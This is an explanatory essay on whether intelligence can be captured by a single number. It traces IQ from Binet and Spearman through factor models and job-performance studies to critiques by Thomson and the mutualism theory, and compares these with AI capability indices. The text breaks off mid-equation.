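# Can Intelligence Be Measured by a Single Number?

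## What a single number for intelligence claims

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. For about a century, psychologists have used one number, the intelligence quotient (IQ), to summarize how a person's intelligence compares with other people's. In the 2020s, research groups began to publish single scores for artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. For nearly as long as the tests have existed, people have disputed whether one number can express how intelligent a person or a machine is.

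A psychologist tests an eight-year-old girl and reports an IQ of 125. In November 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported this as a record, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. What does someone claim by reporting either number?

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, likens it to an IQ test because it combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) to capture a broad capability. But Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that a score can't be interpreted by itself. Readers can compare Fable 5.2's 174 with other models' scores. It is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between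 the two models that fix the scale. The model is not 49 points ahead of the girl, because the scale includes no humans and her number comes from a different comparison.

### From mental age to a place in the group

The first IQs were about ages. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale of 30 tasks in France, to pick out schoolchildren who needed extra help. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023), in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, recount that the 1908 revision gave each child a "mental level", with the performance of only 200 children as the yardstick. Americans later called this the mental age. A child who does as well as a typical ten-year-old has a mental age of 10, whatever her birthday. The German psychologist William Stern then proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and others multiplied the result by 100 to get rid of the decimals:

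IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ actual age)

A girl of 8 with a mental age of 10 therefore scores 100 × 10/8 = 125.

The same lead in mental age produces a different quotient at different ages. A child two years ahead scores 150 at age four, 125 at eight and 117 at twelve. The quotient stops making sense for adults, because average performance does not keep rising every year, and it is unclear what a mental age of 50 would mean for a 40-year-old. Thurstone, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of psychologists, found it "rather peculiar" to measure children's intelligence in terms of age at all. He suggested comparing an eight-year-old with other eight-year-olds, by percentile rank or by the standard deviation of their scores (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average).

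Modern tests follow the second suggestion. The tester takes the child's raw score, subtracts the average for her age group and divides by that group's standard deviation. The result, z, is her distance from the average in standard deviations, and

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the girl gets 60 points on a test where eight-year-olds average 50, with a standard deviation of 6. Then z = 10/6, or about 1.67, and her IQ is 125. It's the same figure as Stern's, but it now means that about 95 in 100 children of her age score lower, if the scores follow the usual bell curve.

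So the modern score gives a position in a group, not an amount of anything. If every eight-year-old, including the girl, scored ten points higher, all their IQs would stay the same. If the test's publisher compared her with a stronger group, one that averaged 54 with the same spread, she would have an IQ of 115 with the same 60 points, although nothing about her had changed. She is also not 25% more intelligent than a child with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. An IQ of 0 would only mean a score six and two-thirds standard deviations below the average.

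### Correlation, factor and loading

An IQ test usually consists of several smaller tests, such as vocabulary, puzzles and memory for digits. One reason to add up the scores is that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists express how closely two sets of scores go together with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the scores rise in perfect step, 0 when they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative when people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

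The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. Researchers have since found positive correlations across many mental tests and populations, a pattern they call the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. Scores on one test can therefore account for about 20 to 25% of the differences in scores on another (the square of the correlation), so the connection is real but leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Edward Thorndike, another contributor to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, remarked that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles.

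Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing many correlated scores with a few computed variables, called factors. A loading measures how strongly a test is related to a factor. The figures below are invented but realistic in size.

| Test | Correlation with vocabulary | Correlation with number series | Correlation with memory span | Loading on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
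| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Memory span | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.6 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings reproduces the correlation between them. For vocabulary and number series, that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other two pairs work the same way. Some set of loadings will usually fit three tests, but ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so there may be no set that fits.

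Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores associated with the factor. That share is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for number series and 36% for memory span, or about half on average. Psychologists call a factor the general factor, or g, when all the tests in a battery load positively on it. Gignac and Szodorai report that g typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the differences in performance on real IQ batteries. The rest reflects narrower abilities and measurement error.

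This arithmetic can't settle whether g is a thing in the head, because the same table fits both of the readings that Holden and Tanenbaum distinguish. On one, g lies behind the test scores and produces them. On the other, g emerges from the correlations and produces nothing, much as an inflation rate is computed from prices without raising any price.

### What the word means

In the 1921 symposium, leading American psychologists defined intelligence in such different ways that their answers don't settle the matter. Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's scale for the United States, defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. For Thorndike, it meant responding well, with truth or fact as the standard, while Herbert Woodrow called it a capacity to acquire capacity. Thurstone's definition, the most elaborate, was the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction, rethink it by imagining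 alternatives, and have the will to carry out the new version.

These definitions differ in substance as well as wording. If Thurstone is right, perseverance is part of intelligence, so a sharp analyst who never acts on the analysis lacks some intelligence. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, wanted to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry from the measurement. The two could agree on every fact about two children and still disagree about which was more intelligent.

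Terman (1921), in his contribution to the symposium, warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. Two years later another American psychologist, Edwin Boring, did more or less that when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Boring's definition makes every intelligence test automatically right, which leaves nothing to ask about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

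Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features recurred: intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with its surroundings, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent copes with different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns into a formula.

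This is a fair summary of the common ground, but it gets there by leaving out whether intelligence is one ability or several, which matters most for a single number. Among the psychologists in the collection, Anne Anastasi calls intelligence a composite of several functions and denies that it is a unitary ability, while Arthur Jensen calls it a general factor running through all types of performance. An ability to achieve goals in many environments is compatible with either view. Howard Gardner's entry raises a further difficulty, since he counts only problems and products that some culture values, and cultures value different things.

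Gignac and Szodorai wanted one definition of intelligence for both people and machines. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes, such as attention, vision and hearing. For artificial intelligence, they replace the person with an artificial system and the processes with computational algorithms. They agree with Legg and Hutter that success at goals is the core of intelligence, but object that the earlier definition does not require the goals to be new, specify maximal capacity, or mention the mechanism. They also reject two definitions from AI research. François Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, and they object that learning is only one of many human abilities. They consider Pei Wang's definition, based on adaptation, too broad because adaptation includes processes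 such as skin tanning in sunlight.

Novelty matters most here. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who practised repeating strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, where a typical adult manages seven. In another experiment, training on digits did not improve memory for letters. The students had acquired an expertise, so an examiner could no longer interpret their digit scores in the same way as anybody else's. The same worry applies to an AI model whose developers trained it on material resembling the test. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the training history would not matter if the system reached its goals across enough environments. The choice of definition can therefore change what a machine's score is evidence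 of, even when nobody disputes the score.

### Three claims that come apart

A person who calls 125 or 174 a measure of intelligence may have any of three claims in mind:

- The ordering claim: any two minds can be ranked as more, less or equally intelligent.
- The common-cause claim: one underlying ability explains why scores on different tests go together.
- The usefulness claim: one number predicts enough to justify decisions, whatever lies behind it.

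These claims need different evidence, and people have held one while denying another. Thorndike is the clearest case, because he accepted a limited usefulness claim but rejected the common-cause claim. He wrote that the value of a test score lies in "prophesying" how well a person will do in other intellectual tasks. A 12-year-old's score would predict book-learning rather accurately, thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and dealing with people perhaps less accurately still. These predictions were better than the guesses of parents and teachers. But Thorndike thought it contradicted everything known about the organisation of intellect to suppose that the tests had measured some general power that determines a child's ability in every intellectual task. Similarly, Thurstone was not sure that anyone had ever measured intelligence as such, and thought that schools and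 employers didn't need to, so long as a test predicted the particular thing they cared about.

The common-cause claim can also hold where the ordering claim fails. Gignac and Szodorai note that researchers have found general factors among people, among dogs and among orangutans. Even if each of these factors reflects a real ability, it would not follow that a given dog ranks above or below a given orangutan, because each factor comes from differences within one species on tests made for that species.

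People can be ranked on a set of tests even if their scores have no common cause. If one child beats another on every test, the first ranks higher however the tests are weighted, whether one ability or ten produced the scores. Ranking them is harder when each does better on some tests. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist whom Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes as denying that general intelligence exists, points out that young children are fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners, and that the two abilities can conflict. Ranking a child against an adult would first require deciding how much planning counts relative to learning.

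AI models pose the same problem. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. (Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so Astra's overall score had become 169 by November.) Bogaart and colleagues later put the probability that Astra is the more capable of the two at 99%. The 99% applies only if "more capable" means higher on the overall index, and a programmer choosing between the two models in September would have had good reason to use the software engineering scores instead.

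Finally, a ranking can be sound and still be a poor basis for a decision. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The index may well have ranked those two correctly against other models, but a manager deciding whether to hand over the work needed to know whether they could do it to an employee's standard. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks tend not to show this: designers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of people,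 designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the test.

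## The case that one general ability exists

People who believe in a general ability argue that it is real, that it makes some people do better than others on nearly every mental task, and that IQ scores measure it well but imperfectly. Charles Spearman proposed such an ability in 1904, and the American researchers Arthur Jensen, John Carroll and Linda Gottfredson defended the idea in the 1990s with far more data. In a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, Gottfredson described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and denied that it was merely book learning or skill at taking tests.

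### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman (1904) describes in *General Intelligence* how he tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. He saw them one at a time at his house and measured how small a difference each could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey and two weights. He used three rankings of their intelligence. The school ranked the children by cleverness at lessons, and the two oldest children each ranked the others by "sharpness and common sense out of school".

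All nine correlations between the sensory tests and the rankings were positive, and they averaged 0.38. If sharp senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half of the correlations should have been negative.

Spearman thought the true connection was much stronger, because error in measuring either thing weakens the correlation between them. To correct for this, he used how well the measures of each thing agreed with one another. The sensory tests had an average correlation of 0.25 with one another, and the intelligence rankings 0.55. He divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these averages, which gave 0.38 ÷ √(0.25 × 0.55), or about 1. Two further calculations gave 1.04 and 0.96, and Spearman took the average, which was almost exactly 1. This implied that whatever the three senses had in common was the same thing that cleverness and common sense had in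 common.

Twenty-four children are a small sample for such a strong conclusion. A modest correlation became a perfect one because Spearman counted everything the three senses did not share as error. At another school, the first formula also gave 1.04, though no real correlation can exceed 1.

The second school makes a better case. It prepared boys for Harrow, and Spearman had their examination results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, as well as a test of pitch and a ranking of musical talent. He reported these correlations for the 22 boys who took music lessons:

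| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

With one exception, the figures fall or stay level from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. The music column is the most surprising, since musical talent correlated more strongly with Latin and Greek (0.63) than with a good ear for pitch (0.40). That is hard to explain if music depends on a separate faculty, but it is what we would expect if all six measures draw on one ability and Classics draws on it most.

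Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He added that the law needed much broader evidence before anyone accepted it. He was right, because a correlation of 0.7 among 22 boys has a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than many of the differences that make up the hierarchy.

### The model and the tetrad test

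Spearman's idea amounts to a simple model of any test score:

score = loading × g + specific part + error

Here g is the person's general ability, in standard deviations from the average. The specific part is whatever ability only this test requires, and the error covers influences such as lucky guesses and bad nights. In the model, the specific part and the error on one test are unrelated to those on any other. Two tests can therefore correlate only through g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

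Take the three invented tests from the previous section, with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for memory span, and add a test of copying symbols with a loading of 0.5. The model predicts six correlations:

| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number series | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and memory span | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
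| Vocabulary and symbol copying | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Number series and memory span | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Number series and symbol copying | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Memory span and symbol copying | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

A researcher with real data sees only the correlations, never g or the loadings. But the model still makes a prediction that the researcher can check. Split the four tests into two pairs, multiply the two correlations, then do the same with a different split and subtract:

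0.56 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0

Spearman later called this a tetrad difference. It has to be zero because each product contains all four loadings once (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168). The remaining split, 0.40 × 0.42, also gives 0.168. Ten tests contain 210 sets of four, so the model could fail in many places. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are fairly close to equal, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

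The tetrad test was meant to prove that one common factor was enough to explain the correlations between mental tests. Older psychology had divided the mind into faculties such as memory, attention and imagination. If the tetrad differences were zero throughout a large and varied battery, the common factor and a factor specific to each test would account for the results, leaving nothing for those faculties to explain.

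The model can fail when some tests share something that the others lack. Suppose number series and memory span both reward being comfortable with digits, which raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. The product for that split becomes 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208, and subtracting 0.168 leaves 0.04 instead of zero.

Spearman had already run into this in 1904. When he compared two Latin examinations with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair correlated only 0.86 with the element common to the French pair, so about a quarter of each element was specific to its language. He treated this as an exception for very similar activities. Later researchers gave larger batteries of tests to more people and found many more exceptions. Verbal tests correlated with one another more than g alone could explain, and so did spatial tests. The strict one-factor model was wrong, and Thurstone concluded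 that psychologists should start from several abilities instead.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* that researchers added group factors for families of similar tests. These factors also correlate positively with one another, so researchers who kept the general factor, g, could move it to a level above them.

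Carroll did the most to establish this picture. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 data sets that other researchers had collected over most of the twentieth century, and he sorted abilities into three levels. The bottom level contains about 70 narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle level contains eight broad ones, including reasoning with unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, memory and visual perception. The top level is g. A person's memory span thus depends partly on g, partly on a broad memory ability, and partly on something specific to repeating lists.

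Carroll's hierarchy fits the data far better than Spearman's original model, but it is a weaker claim. General ability no longer explains every correlation, and knowing someone's g leaves a lot unknown about their abilities. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in intelligence test scores, a little above Gignac and Szodorai's range.

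Jensen argued that g is not merely school knowledge, because how strongly a test depends on g has little to do with its subject matter. Repeating a string of digits in the order heard depends only weakly on g. Repeating the same digits backwards depends on g about twice as much, because the person has to hold them in mind and rearrange them. Jensen also pointed to reaction times, which require almost no knowledge. Troche and colleagues showed 228 young adults one, two or four boxes and had them press a key when a sign appeared in one of them. How much people slowed down as the number of boxes grew was related to the general factor from 18 pencil-and-paper subtests.

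Vocabulary lessons seem unlikely to produce that result, but nobody has identified what does. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed or working memory capacity. According to Troche and colleagues, no single process found so far correlates perfectly with g or fully accounts for the positive manifold.

### Do different test batteries find the same g?

If g depended on which tests a psychologist chose, different batteries should produce different general factors. Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Just One g* (2004) with 436 adults who had each taken three batteries. The three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In 2008 Johnson and two colleagues repeated the analysis with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Many of these tests involved perception and dexterity instead of words. Most of the correlations between the general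 factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved a battery of four very similar puzzles, and the lowest was 0.77.

This is probably the best evidence that g doesn't depend on which tasks a test-maker chooses. The exception also fits the theory, since four similar puzzles are a poor sample of mental tasks. However, agreement between batteries isn't enough to show that g is a common cause, because large batteries might also agree if they all drew on the same mixture of separate processes.

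These correlations are also between statistical factors, which exclude measurement error and whatever is specific to each test, so actual IQ scores agree less closely. If two tests correlate at 0.8, which is typical of good ones, a person's two scores will differ by seven or eight points on average.

### School results and health

IQ predicts school results better than almost anything else. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from an ability test at age 11 to their national exams at 16. The general factor from the ability test correlated 0.81 with a general factor from the exam results. The ability factor accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics results but only 18% in art and design.

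Both measures are tests, and schooling raises IQ scores as well as grades, as a sceptic can fairly point out. But the children took the ability test five years earlier, at age 11, and their scores from that one morning predicted a good deal about their results after hundreds of hours of further study.

Health is a more surprising case, because nobody designed IQ tests to predict it. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies covering more than a million people who had taken intelligence tests early in life. Each additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) was associated with a 24% lower risk of death over follow-ups of 17 to 69 years. Adjusting for childhood social class hardly changed this figure. Adjusting for education cut the association by about half, so much of it may come from the extra schooling that higher scorers get and the jobs and incomes that follow.

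Gottfredson argued that one ability would matter in such different places because g is the ability to deal with complexity. Even outside of tests, people face many small problems, such as following a medicine's dosing instructions or noticing an early symptom. If so, g should matter more as tasks become more complicated. The usual evidence for that came from the workplace.

### Job performance: 0.51 or 0.31?

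In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring methods. They estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.23 for unskilled work, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, and 0.58 for professional and managerial work. The 0.51 figure made ability tests look like the natural centre of any hiring system. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered that estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

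Both numbers are correlations that researchers have adjusted upwards. The raw correlations in such studies tend to be between 0.2 and 0.25. One adjustment, which both camps accept, allows for error in supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the researcher divides the raw correlation by √0.60, or 0.77, so 0.24 becomes 0.31.

They disagree about range restriction. Suppose a firm tests its applicants and hires the half with the highest scores. It can rate only the people it hired, and their scores are bunched at the top, so the test seems to predict less among them than it would among all the applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring this way shrinks the spread of scores to 60% of what it was, which would justify raising the observed correlation by about two thirds.

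But in about 80% of studies, researchers give the test to people who already work at the firm, which hired them by some other method such as an interview. Interview ratings correlate only modestly with ability, so choosing people by interview barely narrows the spread of their test scores. If the two correlate at 0.5 or less and the firm hires more than one applicant in ten, the spread stays at 90% or more of its original size. Researchers could usually calculate a correction only from studies of applicants, where hiring narrows the spread a lot, but they had been applying it to every study.

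Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the argument is mainly conceptual and that so large a revision needs empirical evidence. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth identified conditions under which range restriction matters among current employees too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, grant that it can matter, but only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the firm hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the typical study met these conditions, and their argument seems stronger on this point.

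Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, raise an objection that is harder to dismiss. They doubt that supervisors' ratings measure performance well. In older data that Hunter gathered, ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches the employee do the work. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the disputed method can't explain the gap. The correlation with training performance was also high, at 0.55 among about 26,000 trainees at ten US Navy schools.

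Sackett and colleagues answer that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best while someone is watching. A supervisor sees months of ordinary work, which also depends on effort and getting along with colleagues. So the two camps are measuring partly different things, and an employer has to decide which matters more. An air force that needs someone to repair a radio correctly may care most about the hands-on figure.

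Schmidt and Hunter's higher estimate rested on studies that are now more than 50 years old. For studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a corrected correlation of only 0.22, from 153 samples with 40,740 people. Sackett and colleagues mention one suggested reason for the lower figure, that manufacturing has declined and employers now count teamwork as part of good performance. Cucina and Hayes find the trend paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and complexity is supposed to make ability matter more. The dispute continues, and both joined Kulikowski, Ones, Viswesvaran, Oh and others in writing *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

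The revision also reduces how much an ability test adds to other methods. Sackett and colleagues combined six common predictors, including structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions. Leaving out the ability test lowered the combined correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. Cucina and Hayes would reply that some of the other methods indirectly measure ability, since tests of job knowledge correlate about 0.50 with it.

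### What a correlation of 0.31 means for one applicant

Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so test scores account for about a tenth of the differences in job performance. That is still useful to an employer who hires thousands of people. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve, the top fifth of applicants on the test will perform, on average, 0.43 standard deviations above the average applicant.

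Test scores are less reliable for predicting how a single applicant will perform. Someone with an IQ of 115 in a pool that averages 100 has an expected performance 0.31 standard deviations above the pool's average, but about 37% of such people will perform below average. If an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score, that person will perform better than the other about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be 67% using Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51, and 57% using the estimate for this century.

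The correlation of 0.31 is an average over many settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it lies between about 0.13 and 0.49 in the middle 80% of them, and an employer usually doesn't know where in that range a particular job falls.

Defenders of testing point out that the alternatives to a weak predictor are often worse. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025), which concerns decisions in clinics and schools, argues that replacing standardized tests with unstandardized judgement adds subjectivity and error. It recommends combining the score with other valid information by rules fixed in advance. For hiring, the revised estimates only partly support this argument. Unstructured interviews correlate 0.19 with performance, which is worse than the test. Structured interviews correlate 0.42, which is better than the test, and would pick the stronger of two applicants about 64%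 of the time.

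## How a general factor can appear without a general ability

The results from schools, medical records and workplaces support the usefulness claim more directly than the common-cause claim, which depends mostly on the correlations between tests. Critics of the common-cause claim accept that these correlations are real and that g, the general factor, summarizes them well. But they deny that the correlations show that a general ability exists, because several other mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

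### Why positive correlations always produce a general factor

Factor analysis will find a general factor in any set of tests that all correlate positively. In one common method, the researcher gives each test a weight, adds up the weighted scores, and looks for the weights that make people's totals differ the most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the researcher could just make them all enormous.) With two tests, the variance of the totals, which is the square of their standard deviation, is

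variance = w₁² + w₂² + 2 × w₁ × w₂ × r

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and r is the correlation. If r is positive but one of the weights is negative, the last term is negative, and the researcher can raise the variance by making both weights positive. More tests just add more terms of this kind, one for each pair. So the best weights are all positive, and every test correlates positively with the total, which is all it takes to have a general factor. The algebra is the same whatever produced the scores, including AI models taking benchmarks.

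Wim Krijnen proved in 2004 that the same is true of hierarchies of factors. If all the correlations are positive, a researcher can always find a single factor at the top with positive loadings on the factors below it.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example with cars in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The leading factor in ten measurements of different models correlates positively with price, weight, length, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy. It roughly measures how big a car is. That's a useful summary, but no single part of a car makes it long, heavy and expensive.

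The algebra doesn't determine how strong the factor will be, so Shalizi ran a simulation. The program drew random correlations between 0 and 1 for five imaginary tests, then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people with those correlations. Over a thousand repetitions, a single factor accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in scores. That is within the usual range for g on real IQ batteries, even though nothing in the program represented an ability.

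The comparison slightly favors the random numbers, because real batteries often have ten or more tests, and adding a sixth imaginary test lowered the average to 43%. But the percentage mostly reflects the size of the correlations. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, one factor will describe 45% of the differences, so the 45% adds no information to the 0.45.

The random scores did fail Spearman's stricter criterion, that the correlation between two tests equal the product of their loadings. In Shalizi's first set, the loadings of the first and fifth tests implied a correlation of 0.52, but the actual correlation was 0.24. A large general factor can therefore easily arise by accident, but the orderly hierarchy of correlations that Spearman found among his schoolboys needs further explanation.

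A general factor could come from a common cause that is not an ability. Shalizi imagines that verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills are entirely separate and depend on different genes and parts of the brain. Poor nutrition, illness and stress in childhood could still hold back all three. The skills would then correlate, and the general factor would measure how favourable people's childhoods had been.

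### Thomson's thousands of small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, found an explanation for the hierarchy that needs no common cause. He published the first version in 1916, using dice to generate the scores, and defended the idea for decades.

Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small abilities, which Thomson called bonds. They are equally important and completely independent, so being good at one doesn't make a person any more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their abilities on those bonds. Suppose also that a vocabulary test uses 64% of the bonds, number series 49%, memory span 36% and symbol copying 25%.

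Any two tests will overlap by chance. Vocabulary uses 6,400 abilities, and we would expect number series to use 49% of those, or 3,136. Because the abilities are independent, only the shared ones make the two scores go together. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the numbers used, or 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. For any two tests with shares p₁ and p₂, the size of the pool cancels out:

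expected correlation = (p₁ × p₂) ÷ √(p₁ × p₂) = √(p₁ × p₂)

The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair of tests | Abilities shared, out of 10,000 | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number series | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and memory span | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and symbol copying | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Number series and memory span | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Number series and symbol copying | 1,225 | 0.35 |
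| Memory span and symbol copying | 900 | 0.30 |

Spearman's model produced exactly the same correlations from one general ability with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which are the square roots of Thomson's shares, so the tetrad differences are again zero. A psychologist who had only the correlations could not tell whether one ability or 10,000 had produced them.

Shalizi tried a version of this with 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ battery. The simulated scores depended on 2,766 independent abilities, and each test used at least 232 of them. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. One factor nevertheless described 48% of the differences in scores, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having a single factor. (The 48% was on the high side. Over a thousand repetitions the average was 29%.)

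In Thomson's model, the general factor corresponds to a person's total across the whole pool. Two large batteries that sample the same pool will both approximately measure that total, so the model can also explain Johnson's finding that different batteries produce nearly the same g.

Tredoux (2025) objects that this total is general ability under another name. If every bond can contribute to any test, the pool is just a general ability divided into parts. Chance alone also does not produce the hierarchy, because Thomson has to assume that some tests use more of the pool than others, and those shares play the same role as Spearman's loadings.

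Tredoux is right that the total would predict performance just as g does, and the difference between the two theories may not matter to an employer. But it affects what a scientist should expect to find. If there is one general ability, two people with the same g have something in common, perhaps fast or efficient neurons. In Thomson's model, they may have reached the same total with very different strengths, and changing any one of the 10,000 abilities would hardly affect that total.

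A more serious problem is that Thomson's model can't explain why verbal tests cluster with other verbal tests in real data. Because the model selects each test's bonds at random, no two tests overlap more than the share of bonds each one uses would imply. Shalizi acknowledges that the model passes statistical tests for a single factor too easily, whereas real IQ batteries fail them. David Bartholomew and colleagues have since extended the model to allow several factors, but Conway and colleagues point out that this version still doesn't connect the bonds to any known psychological process.

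Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three other objections, summarized in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006). First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should use few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while similar-looking tests, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, although losing shared bonds should impair skills generally. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) reply in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that it is uncertain whether the findings behind these objections are robust.

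The heritability of g doesn't show that g is a real cause, though some people treat it as evidence. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, and any sum of heritable traits is also heritable. For example, height has a heritability of about 0.8 in rich countries and the level of certain blood fats about 0.5, so adding the two would give a heritable number with no biological meaning. If Thomson's small abilities were each partly genetic, their total would be too.

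### Mutualism: abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, test scores correlate because no test measures only one thing. If each test did, the correlations would disappear. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory in 2006 in which the abilities themselves become correlated as a child grows up.

They compare the mind to a lake. A researcher who measured the water quality, plants and fish in many lakes might find that lakes that did well on one measure also did well on the others, and could extract a general factor. Ecologists could explain this factor without a hidden lake quality, because clear water helps plants grow and plants help keep water clear. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently.

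The model borrows an equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

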